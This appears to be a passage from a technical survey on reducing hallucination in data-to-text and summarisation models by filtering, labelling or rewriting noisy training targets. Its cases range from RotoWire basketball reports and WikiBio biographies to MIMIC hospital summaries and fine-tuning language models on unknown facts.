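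*Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation* (2018) also uses results calculated from the table, but to improve generation rather than to clean the targets. Its model had higher BLEU scores than neural models that did not use them.

### More accurate but shorter reports

Wang trained each of three existing models separately on the original and the trimmed reports, changing nothing else, and tested them on the original test set. A program extracted records from each output and compared them with the table.

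| Model | Training reports | Extracted records that are correct | BLEU | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-CC | Original | 74.80% | 14.19 | 1.00 |
| ED-CC | Trimmed | 79.88% | 8.68 | 0.61 |
| NCP | Original | 87.47% | 16.50 | 0.96 |
| NCP | Trimmed | 91.46% | 10.25 | 0.53 |
| ENT | Original | 91.87% | 16.12 | 0.84 |
| ENT | Trimmed | 93.09% | 10.17 | 0.57 |

All three models became more accurate, but their BLEU scores fell sharply. BLEU multiplies a score for matching words by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. Without the penalty, ED-CC scores 14.2 both before and after trimming, NCP rises from 17.2 to 19.3, and ENT falls from 19.2 to 17.8. Most of the drop in BLEU therefore comes from shorter outputs. The models had stopped writing about winning streaks and upcoming games, which the references still contain.

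Training on trimmed reports also made ENT's outputs more repetitive. Almost all of them gave the score and then described one team as "the superior shooters", a pattern already present in its original outputs.

The accuracy figures probably understate the benefit. Invented claims about the next game don't lower the score, because the program can't extract records from them.

Trimming also leaves errors about what is in the table. Wang read the reports that two models, both trained on the trimmed and enlarged dataset, wrote for 30 games. About 3% of the sentences were unsupported, but 9% to 12% contradicted the table. One example was praise for the Miami Heat for forcing 20 turnovers by the Philadelphia 76ers, when the Heat had committed them.

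Thomson and colleagues object that trimming removes some of the most common sentences in real reports, such as those about each team's next opponent. They kept the original reports and added the missing facts to the input, including the date, the stadium and both teams' next games. Over ten training runs, the share of correct records rose from 0.70 to 0.75, and BLEU did not change significantly. The choice of facts was sensible, because *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) reports that wrong names in generated RotoWire reports mostly come from statements about the next game.

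### Deleting sentences from chart summaries

An entailment classifier can check descriptions when no one has written matching rules. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues, 2023) used one on chart summaries. In a sample of 50 human-written summaries, 20 contained information that was not in the chart.

They first confirmed that unsupported sentences in the training data cause hallucination by inserting sentences written by GPT-2 into the clean summaries of a chart dataset. A model trained on the clean version produced no unsupported content in 50 outputs, while a model trained on the altered version produced it 27 times.

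For the real data, each chart was converted to text, and every target sentence with an entailment score below 0.3 was deleted. The filter made mistakes in 31 of 100 checked summaries, partly because the entailment classifier was trained on ordinary prose rather than lists of values. Even so, outputs with unsupported information fell from 18 to 4 out of 50. In a separate test, 25 raters reported outside information in 17% of judgements, down from 38%.

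As with the basketball reports, the outputs became shorter. After filtering, 28% of them were one sentence long. The raters' average informativeness score fell from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, which could be due to chance.

### Labelling noisy biographies instead of removing them

*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) notes that cleaning has worked on moderately noisy datasets such as E2E, while researchers have tried other methods on noisier ones. One of the noisier datasets is WikiBio, which pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's opening. About 62% of these openings contain information that is not in the box.

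Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tried filtering WikiBio first. The measure of noise was the share of a target's words that don't occur in the table:

$$\text{noise} = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

where $W_y$ is the set of words in the target and $W_x$ the set in the input. Training on only the cleanest 20% of the data lowered BLEU from 41.0 to 31.9, with almost no gain in precision.

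Filippova's alternative keeps every example. It sorts the training data into five equal groups by noise and labels each input with its group, so the model learns how the targets in each group differ. When the model writes a new biography, its input always carries the cleanest group's label. Aharoni and colleagues' marker for news summaries works the same way with two groups.

Word overlap wrongly penalises paraphrases, so Filippova also tried a measure that compares two models, one given the table and one given only the earlier words of the target. A word counts as noise if the model with the table predicts a different word and also gives the actual word less probability than the other model does. Suppose the target says that someone "is a French writer", but the table gives only the occupation. After "is a", the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability, while the other model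 gives some probability to any nationality, so "French" counts as noise. If the person's name has two words, the sentence has six words and one is noise, so its score is 0.17. Cao and colleagues later compared similar probabilities in EntFA, but used them to decide whether an entity was true.

The two measures can disagree widely. One target describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager, although the table has no field for occupation. It scores high on the word-overlap measure but zero on the second, because the table lists the names of his clubs and his years as a manager, which make his occupation clear.

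The next table shows the results. PARENT compares the output with both the reference and the table. For the last two columns, people rated descriptions of 200 test examples.

| Training data | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Faithful | Table cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, no labels | 41.0 | 75.9 | 42.0 | 51% | 4.5 |
| Cleanest 20% only | 31.9 | 76.3 | 37.7 | – | – |
| All, labels from word overlap | 36.5 | 79.5 | 40.9 | 76% | 4.3 |
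| All, labels from the two models | 36.1 | 78.5 | 40.3 | 66% | 4.5 |

The models in the second and third rows learn clean writing from the same examples. Adding the other 80% of the training examples, with labels, improved both precision and recall by 3.2 points, so the model evidently still learns something useful about describing a person from the noisy examples.

The labels from word overlap gave the most faithful descriptions, but these were also shorter than the descriptions from the other labels. Filippova suggests that word overlap may simply mark the shortest targets as clean. The same bias could explain some of the poor recall after filtering. Filtering might also do less damage today because models are pretrained. Filippova's model had to learn English from WikiBio alone, while Ladhak and colleagues' BART had already been pretrained on English text when filtering removed half of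 its E2E training data.

### Filtering descriptions written by language models

Developers now often use a large language model to write the training descriptions, then filter the results. For *CoddLLM* (2025), a language model described rows of real tables, and a filter kept 46,300 high-scoring descriptions. *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2024) instead uses a model to extract facts from existing sentences, which makes the input fit the target, as Dušek and colleagues' corrections do. Data-QuestEval, an automatic check that generates questions from one side of a pair and looks for the answers in the other, then removed less than 2% of the pairs, leaving 5.95 million.

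The paper treats this low figure as a sign that the extracted facts are reliable, but it could equally mean that the check misses errors. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, tested Data-QuestEval on machine-written restaurant descriptions from E2E. Data-QuestEval detected only 6% of the descriptions that people had marked as containing added facts. The human labels are also doubtful, because the annotators' agreement on added facts was 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

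Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained a checker, XQDT, to label each fact as correct, wrong, omitted or extra. Extra facts were the hardest to identify, since the checker can't copy them from the input. On artificial errors, the best version had an F1 of 82 for extra facts, compared with 18 for a prompted GPT-5.1. This test puts GPT-5.1 at a disadvantage because an answer counts only if it words the fact exactly as expected. For a test on real errors, people checked a sample of KELM, a set of 18 million machine-written descriptions. The two models scored almost the same on it, at 69 and 68. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues propose using XQDT to select cleaner training data, though their experiments use it to find errors and revise outputs.

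Filtering may not make up for poor targets. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, fine-tuned the same large model on different datasets and tested it on five kinds of data, including weather forecasts and ice hockey results. In most of the five, training on a filtered set of automatically built pairs led to more errors and lower coverage than training on WebNLG, which has about 40,000 pairs with human-written descriptions.

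Fine-tuning is also less necessary than it was, and developers who can rely on a prompt instead have no training targets to clean. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with recent language models that were only prompted. The prompted models contradicted or omitted fewer of the input's facts, and their advantage grew with the number of facts.

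## Hospital summaries, where filtering leaves too little

A filter can remove half of the training examples for restaurant descriptions without visible harm, partly because each description mentions so few facts, whereas a hospital summary mentions dozens. Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, found so many unsupported entities in one hospital's summaries that even a filter allowing some of them removed 87% of the training data. They compared this filter with a method that rewrites the faulty sentences and keeps every example.

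### What the notes leave out

The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, whose Brief Hospital Course section describes the stay. Adams and colleagues used this section as the target and all notes written before discharge as the input. The average input has 29 notes and about 7,550 tokens, and the average target has 370 tokens in 23.5 sentences.

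The average target mentions 50 entities, but only 30 of them have a match in the notes. In his 2024 thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Griffin Adams suggests that the database may lack some of the notes, the doctor may describe events from the day of discharge, or the information may appear only in tables. Some of the information may never have reached the record. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, a Japanese study, lists referral documents, outpatient records and the doctor's own memory among the possible sources. Like the critics' names in the New York Times summaries, such details may be correct, but their source is missing from the model's input.

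The thesis's figures imply that roughly 70% of the diagnoses and almost 80% of the procedures in the targets have a match in the notes, but fewer than half of the medications do. A model that imitates these targets is therefore often trained to name medications that have no match in the notes.

### Matching drugs, diagnoses and procedures

Doctors use many abbreviations and synonyms, so a search for the same words would miss many matches. Adams and colleagues found the entities with Amazon Comprehend Medical, a tagger for medical text. It gives each diagnosis codes from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, and each medication codes from RxNorm, a catalogue of drug names. If $c_x$ is the set of codes for an entity in the target and $c_y$ the set for an entity in the notes, their code overlap is

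$$\frac{|c_x \cap c_y|}{|c_x| + |c_y|}$$

Two identical sets score 0.5, the highest possible value, and 0.4 is enough for a match. For example, two entities with five codes each must share at least four to match.

Two entities also match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.75. A further score measures the words they share, giving more weight to rare ones. If the average of all three scores is at least 0.4, the entities also match. Procedures, treatments and tests have no codes in this system, so the program compares only their wording. Adams and colleagues chose the thresholds using pairs that people had labelled.

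Embeddings can match terms that mean different things. In *SPEER*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) applied the same threshold of 0.75 to embeddings from a model trained on medical synonyms. This method matched "WBC" with "White Blood Cell", but it also matched "WBC count", a blood test, with "leukocytosis", the condition of having too many white blood cells. A false mention of leukocytosis in a summary could therefore pass the check if the patient had taken the test, even with a normal result.

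According to the thesis, its matching methods may also be too shallow to recognise all the support in the notes. The true share of supported entities could therefore be higher than 60%.

Adams and colleagues added a second test for whole sentences, because a sentence can be unsupported even if all its entities match. They paired each target sentence with a few similar sentences from the notes and calculated its BERTScore precision, the average similarity between each of its words and the closest word in the notes. A sentence counted as supported if it had no unsupported entity and scored at least 0.75. Only 41% of the sentences passed. One that failed says that social workers followed a patient after a stillbirth, but the notes mention only the stillbirth. Another says that removing a chest tube caused no complications, but the notes mention only the removal.

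### From 45,000 examples to 6,000

Discarding every target with an unsupported entity would have left fewer than 2,000 examples. If each entity had an independent 60% chance of a match, a target with 50 entities would have a $0.6^{50}$ chance of passing, or about one in 120 billion. More targets pass in practice because some stays have much more complete notes than others.

Adams and colleagues therefore used a looser filter. It discarded a target if more than 10% of its entities were unsupported or if the notes covered less than 75% of its tokens. About 6,000 of the 45,000 training examples remained.

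They also tried a filter from Shing and colleagues that checks only the input. It discards a patient's stay if the input has no admission note, which a doctor writes when the patient arrives. In the 5,700 remaining examples, an average of 92% of the entities in each target were supported, up from 60% in the full data. Much of the unsupported content therefore seems to come from gaps in the database. But this doesn't explain so well why patients who spent more days outside intensive care, a period that MIMIC-III's notes don't cover, did not have more unsupported entities in their summaries.

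The next table compares the filters with three methods from earlier sections that keep the whole dataset. Adams and colleagues used each method to train a Longformer, a model related to BART that can read longer inputs. All figures except the number of examples are percentages. Recall is the share of the reference's supported entities that also appear in the output, so leaving out an unsupported entity doesn't lower recall.

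| Training method | Examples | Unsupported entities in output | Sentences judged entailed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45,000 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Filter on unsupported content | 6,000 | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| Filter on admission notes | 5,700 | 20.1 | 61.6 | 41.2 |
| Masking of unsupported entities | 45,000 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 47.7 |
| Loss truncation | 45,000 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
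| Quality labels | 45,000 | 36.5 | 51.5 | 49.0 |

Filtering out unsupported content halved the rate of unsupported entities and lowered recall by only 1.3 points, although the model trained on 13% of the data. This is a clear gain in faithfulness for a small loss of content, even though Adams and colleagues describe filtering as detrimental for small or noisy datasets.

The other three methods barely reduced the rate. Adams and colleagues suspect that loss truncation had little effect because the model did not unlearn habits from the first stage, when it trained on all the data. Masking is open to Cao and colleagues' objection that ignoring a bad word doesn't teach the model what to write instead. After writing "was given", the model still has to name a drug. The quality labels, which had worked well in Filippova's experiments on biographies, had almost no effect on the Longformer and slightly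 raised the rate when Adams and colleagues repeated the experiment with BART.

They did not test Nan and colleagues' method of deleting only the sentences that contain an unsupported entity. About half of the sentences in the target summaries contain no unsupported entities, so this method would have kept far more text than discarding whole summaries.

### Rewriting the unsupported sentences

To rewrite a sentence, a model needs to learn what a good correction looks like, but nobody had corrected these summaries by hand. Adams and colleagues made their own training data by damaging good sentences:

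1. They trained a BART model to repair sentences after a program had deleted a passage and swapped some entities for others from similar sentences.
2. They used this model to create errors. They hid the original entities from it and told it that the sentence contained one more swap than it really did. The model then filled the sentence with plausible but wrong entities.
3. They trained another BART model, the reviser, to recover the original from the damaged sentence and the matching notes. In some examples, they replaced the damaged sentence with an unrelated one from the same summary, so the reviser also learned to ignore a useless sentence and write a new one from the notes.
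4. They ran the reviser on all 595,000 unsupported sentences in the dataset. It wrote ten versions of each, copying more from the notes in some than in others, and a program selected one.

The reviser's loss also penalises bad corrections. Let $x$ be the sentence to revise, $S$ the matching notes, $y^+$ the correct revision and $y^-$ a wrong one. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L = -\log p(y^+ \mid x, S) - \log\big(1 - p(y^- \mid x, S)\big)$$

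The second term grows as the model gives more probability to the wrong revision.

In the example that Adams and colleagues use to introduce the method, the target describes a patient with a frequent cough who received Robitussin and codeine. The notes mention the cough but neither drug. The reviser wrote instead that "she was on BiPAP and had a cough" when she arrived on the floor. According to the notes, the emergency ward had put her on BiPAP, a machine that helps a patient breathe, and then transferred her off it, so the new sentence appears to be false. It would still pass an entity check because the notes mention BiPAP.

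The next table shows results for the Longformer trained on the revised summaries. It includes a simpler method that replaces each unsupported sentence with the most similar sentence from the notes. The last row comes from choosing among the ten versions with a penalty for copying long passages.

| Treatment of unsupported sentences | Unsupported entities in output | Sentences judged entailed | Recall |
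|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Replaced with a sentence from the notes | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Rewritten | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Rewritten, with a penalty for copying | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Rewriting reduced unsupported entities to 3.8%, compared with 18.4% after filtering, and raised recall, which filtering had lowered. Recall probably rose because the reviser adds information from the notes as well as removing errors. The rewritten targets are shorter than the originals (300 tokens instead of 370) but cover 37% of the entities in the notes instead of 27%.

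Simply copying sentences from the notes achieved most of the same reduction, but the style of the output was worse. In one summary, the model trained on copied sentences reproduced the heading "Transfer note" and long lists of heart rate and blood pressure readings.

These automatic measures also give copied text higher scores. To account for this, Adams and colleagues used the reviser to correct the output of the Longformer trained on the original data, then grouped the sentences by how much they copied from the notes. At the same level of copying, the classifier labelled corrected sentences as entailed more often than uncorrected ones. The difference was smaller where nearly all the words were copied.

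Unsupported phrases are easier to delete from radiologists' reports than from hospital summaries because they are so predictable. A radiologist often compares a scan with an earlier one and writes "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained on these reports without the earlier scans learns to invent comparisons. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh (2022) removed the comparisons from chest X-ray reports, either by having GPT-3 rewrite the reports or by using a classifier to find the words to delete. A system retrained on the edited reports had a higher BERTScore than earlier systems, though BERTScore measures similarity to a reference, not hallucination.

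### A clinician's ratings

Over four days, one clinician read the notes of ten patients and rated three summaries per patient from 1 to 5. Consistency means agreement with the notes. The rewritten data here are the version with a penalty for copying, so the clinician did not rate the model with the lowest rate of unsupported entities.

| Training data | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
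|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Filtered | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Rewritten | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Filtering raised consistency by 1.7 points. This is a large gain even with only ten patients, since the standard deviation of the ratings was only about one point. In one case, the model trained on the original data invented the last four of its six sentences. Rewriting added another 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

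Rewriting looks better than filtering mainly in fluency. The model trained on filtered data misspelled "equal" and left out a word in one summary, and Adams and colleagues attribute its lower rating to the small training set. But a difference of 0.7 points between two sets of ten summaries is weak evidence, especially from a single rater.

The model trained on the rewritten data scored lowest on coherence. The reviser works on one sentence at a time, without accounting for its place in the summary. One of the resulting summaries ends by mentioning a repeat chest scan but not its result. Coherence ratings varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 1.34, and this model produced the most coherent summary for three of the ten patients.

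The clinician's ratings confirm that cleaning the data makes summaries more faithful, but the evidence for choosing rewriting over filtering comes mostly from the automatic scores. One of these, the entity score, uses the same matching rules that decided which sentences to rewrite.

### One hundred examples cleaned by hand

Larger models and more data don't remove the problem by themselves. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad fine-tuned Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on unfiltered summaries of about 167,000 stays at a New York hospital. On average across three test sets, 12.6% of the entities in its output had no match in the notes. This fell to 7.8% when they marked the important entities in the notes and trained the model to list the ones it would use in each sentence before writing it.

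Large language models, however, can learn a task from far fewer examples than BART or the Longformer, so people can clean the training data by hand. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* for the instructions that patients receive when they leave hospital. The input was the Brief Hospital Course, and the target was a doctor's plain-language explanation of the stay. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital.

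Two medical students in their final years of training labelled 100 of these explanations and found 286 passages that were wrong or unsupported by the input. Most were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who could draw on the rest of the patient's record. The labelling took each student 36 hours, including time to settle disagreements. Hegselmann and colleagues then removed or replaced the passages by hand.

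They fine-tuned Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) on either the 100 original examples or the 100 cleaned ones. They prompted GPT-4 with either five examples or none, without fine-tuning it. The students then checked each model's summaries for the same 20 patients without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Examples | Errors per summary | Key facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
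| Llama 2 | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning reduced Llama 2's errors by 40% without making it omit more key facts. Most filtering experiments are complicated by a smaller training set, but here the size stayed the same, so the amount of data can't explain the improvement. However, the number of errors varied a lot between patients. If the two sets of 20 summaries were independent samples, a gap this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

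The types of error make the result more convincing. Unsupported medical conditions and medications fell from 25 to 8, while contradictions of the input went from 3 to 4. This fits the pattern in Maynez and colleagues' news summaries, where the targets seemed to explain additions better than misstatements. In one example, the input records only that a patient takes metformin. The model trained on the original data generated an instruction to increase the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day, while the model trained on the cleaned data generated an instruction to continue the same medications as before.

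GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with five cleaned ones. For a model this capable, the doctors' original examples may have done more harm than good, although the differences are small.

Hegselmann and colleagues also tested whether medical entity matching could replace the students' work. They used MedCAT, a tagger that links medical terms to a standard vocabulary, and flagged every term in a summary that had no match in the input. On the doctors' summaries, the students had marked only 7% of the flagged passages, and the method found only 16% of the passages the students had marked. Adding embeddings hardly helped. Many of the errors were ordinary words, such as "mild" before "pneumonia", rather than medical terms. GPT-4 did better, with an F1 of 20 compared with 10 for MedCAT, but was still unreliable. The students agreed on only about half of the passages before discussing them.

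### Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries in 2026

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on doctors' summaries can make a capable model much less faithful. They used the same task with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and compared a plain prompt, fine-tuning on the original doctors' summaries, and two methods that use an automatic detector. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each summary counted errors and rated fluency.

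| Method | Errors | Unsupported conditions, procedures and medications | Contradictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29 | 11 | 8 | 4.05 |
| Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries | 57 | 34 | 7 | 4.53 |
| Prompt, then revision with a detector | 22 | 7 | 5 | 4.53 |
| Training on revised summaries | 15 | 4 | 8 | 4.05 |

Fine-tuning almost doubled the errors while making the summaries more fluent. The increase came almost entirely from unsupported content, mainly conditions, procedures and medications.

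*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) divided doctors' discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and found support for only 18.8% of them in the earlier records. Of the facts in summaries by two language models, 64% to 65% had support. The models' summaries were much shorter but contained slightly more supported facts in total, so training a model on the doctors' summaries may make its own summaries much less faithful to the records.

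The method in the last row of the table does not use doctors' summaries. Llama writes a summary, a detector marks the passages that seem unsupported, and Llama revises them. Training then teaches the model to prefer the revised version to its first attempt. The detector was MedCAT, which had performed poorly in Hegselmann and colleagues' test. It was evidently accurate enough to guide useful revisions, perhaps because the model could keep a flagged passage if it found support in the input. But MedCAT only flags terms that are missing from the input, and the number of contradictions did not fall. They made up 8 of the 15 remaining errors.

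## Large language models, which also draw on what they already know

When a model is trained to summarise patients' notes, an entity filter can compare each training summary with the notes. But people also ask language models for things without attaching a document, such as a biography of a geologist. The model then answers from what it learned in pretraining, so the filter has no source text to check the answer against. To clean the training answers for such requests, developers have to check whether each claim is true, or whether the model already learned it in pretraining.

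Filtering names by what the model already knows can give different results from filtering them by what is in the input. If an article has only the surname "Juncker", a strict entity filter rejects a target containing "Jean-Claude Juncker", but a knowledge-based filter would keep it, since most large models have learned his first name. The reverse may happen with an obscure councillor called Anita Patel. If the article gives her full name, the entity filter keeps the target, but the knowledge-based filter may reject it, even though the model can copy the name from the article without it having appeared in pretraining.

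Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) combine the two checks in *Stick to What You Know*. They accept a claim in a training answer if the prompt supplies it or the model knows it. This suits general questions, but the input must still support every claim in a summary, even those the model knows.

### Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model on answers that are true but new to it. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is located. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers from the model to each question, using ten prompts. If none was correct, they labelled the fact unknown.

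They then kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned these much more slowly than the others, and as it did so, it got worse at answering new questions. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned. A model that has learned a whole training set of known facts should therefore reach about 44%, and one that has learned an evenly mixed set about 36%.

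Filtering out the unknown facts prevented this loss, but so did stopping training early, before the model had learned many of them. With early stopping, the strictest filter, which kept only facts that the model always got right, gave an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on facts that it got right only sometimes.

Since all the training answers were correct, the model was not imitating false statements. It may have learned to guess when it lacked the facts, as a summariser learns to name a town when the article gives none, or the new facts may have damaged its memory of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate these explanations by teaching a model artificial facts. Facts about realistic invented names, such as a city called Bergadena, led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan.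 Facts about random codes did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases, so the result favours interference between similar names.

However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. A habit of guessing would cause most of its errors on the other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another effect from earlier research, in which newly learned names became more probable even where they were irrelevant.

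Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to keep the unknown facts in the training data. They saved a copy of the model after a short period of training on known facts, then penalised the model during further training when its predictions departed from the copy's. Accuracy on familiar facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned almost all the unknown ones.

### Wikipedia text or the model's own answers

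*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extends this research to long answers. It compares training on Wikipedia text with training on answers that the model wrote itself. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each subject, the researchers took the Wikipedia text or ten of the model's own answers.
2. They split the text into single claims.
3. They filtered the claims in one of two ways. An external filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, an entailment classifier, judged that the Wikipedia article supported it. An internal filter used a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true.
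4. They cut every version of an example to the same number of claims and joined these into a paragraph. If no claim was left, the target became a refusal.

The internal filter represents the model's own judgement, although the researchers trained its classifier on MiniCheck's verdicts about a separate group of subjects. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters each on biographies (7,207 subjects), plots of books and films (2,257), and medical terms (500). The table shows Mistral's results on new subjects, measured as the average percentage of claims that the Wikipedia article supports.

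| Training text | Filter | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia | Internal | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Model's answers | Random | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Model's answers | External | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Model's answers | Internal | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

Training on the model's own answers after applying the internal filter gave the highest score in all nine combinations of model and domain, though the lead was only 0.1 points for Llama 2 on plots. Training on accurate reference text sometimes lowered the score. Llama 2 fell from 47.4 to 25.8 when trained on Wikipedia's plot summaries.

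The internal filter produced the best training data, although the external filter's data were more accurate. Wikipedia supported only 80% to 86% of the claims that Mistral's internal filter kept, but by definition all of those that the external filter kept. The internal filter led to better results even though MiniCheck also scored the final outputs, which should have favoured the external filter.

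Following Gekhman and colleagues, the researchers argue that Wikipedia contains many facts the model doesn't know, so training on them encourages it to make claims it can only guess at. The internal filter presumably removes many of these facts from the Wikipedia text, and applying it raised Mistral's score on biographies by 12 points.

Vagueness may also explain part of the result, because a vague claim is easier to get right. The claims that only the internal filter accepted were shorter and less specific. For example, it accepted that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer published books, while only the external filter accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle. In one biography, the fine-tuned model wrote only that Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work". Two people rated the detail in 100 of the model's biographies from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95.

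The answers also became much shorter. Mistral's biographies averaged 63.1 claims before fine-tuning and 10.5 after training on the best dataset, and its refusals rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. Given the scores in the table, a typical biography went from about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims to about 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported. Even training on randomly chosen claims, which shortened the answers to a similar length, produced about half the improvement in the score.

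Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because a Wikipedia article doesn't contain everything about its subject. MiniCheck also makes mistakes. Its labels matched human labels on only 83% of a set of biographical claims.

For short trivia questions, the external filter gave 72.9% correct and the internal one 71.0%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Training on the correct reference answers cut Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%.

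### Choosing familiar examples

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, built a filter called NOVA that selects whole training examples by how familiar they are to the model. The model first answers each training question several times. NOVA measures how much these answers vary, then uses an entailment classifier to group answers with the same meaning and find the group that matches the target. The score is

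$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{\text{share of answers in the matching group}}{\text{variation among all the answers}}$$

If eight of ten answers agree with the target, the numerator is 0.8. If none agree, the numerator is 0 and the example ranks last.

Familiarity alone was a poor measure of training data quality, so they added a second model that rates the quality of each example. The table shows what each part contributes when Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) is trained on 5% of a set of GPT-4 answers. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions.

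| Examples selected | Supported claims in biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| 5%, by quality | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| 5%, by familiarity | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| 5%, by both | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Selecting by familiarity raised accuracy by almost 14 points but made the model much worse at following instructions. Using both scores kept more than half of the gain in accuracy without lowering the MT-Bench score. The small size of the training set can't explain the gain, because selecting the same number of examples by quality alone added less than 2 points.

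NOVA also helped when the model had to answer from retrieved text. Training on the best 15% of an older instruction dataset raised the average score on four question sets from 39.9 to 48.4. But three other filters that don't measure familiarity reached 44 to 45 with the same amount of data, so about half of the improvement probably didn't come from filtering by familiarity.

Deleting a whole answer because of one unfamiliar fact is wasteful, as it was for hospital summaries. Becker and colleagues instead had GPT-5 mini remove the unknown claims and rewrite the rest. To test whether the model being trained knew a claim, they asked it five questions about the claim and sampled two answers to each. They counted the claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. For Qwen3-4B, 79% of the factual claims passed.

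They then asked the fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. The share of supported claims rose from 36% with ordinary training to 56% with the rewritten answers, but refusals rose from 4 to 252. When the model answered, it gave about ten supported claims on average with either kind of training, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rewritten answers, because the people the model still described were probably better known.

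Another experiment changed only the share of known facts among the factual claims in the training data, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed.

| Known facts in the training answers | Supported share in biographies | Supported claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on an even mixture of known and unknown facts was hardly better than training on unknown facts alone. Becker and colleagues saw a benefit only when all the unknown facts were gone, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline. Becker and colleagues tested only one model and one dataset, so it is too early to conclude that partial cleaning is useless. But their result suggests that a filter that misses many bad claims may help little.

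### Filters that keep too many easy examples

A filter that selects familiar examples may leave the model with little practice on difficult ones. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *FaithLens*, for a model that detects unsupported claims. They asked a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge and explain each case in a training set of documents and labelled claims, then discarded the cases where its verdict differed from the label. This removes wrong explanations, but it can also leave too many easy cases, because the large model is most likely to be right on those.

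To preserve variety, they grouped the documents and claims by similarity and used the most central case from each group as a test case. They kept a training example only if showing it to the model made the correct label more probable for at least half of these test cases, which would exclude an example that helps with only one kind of document.

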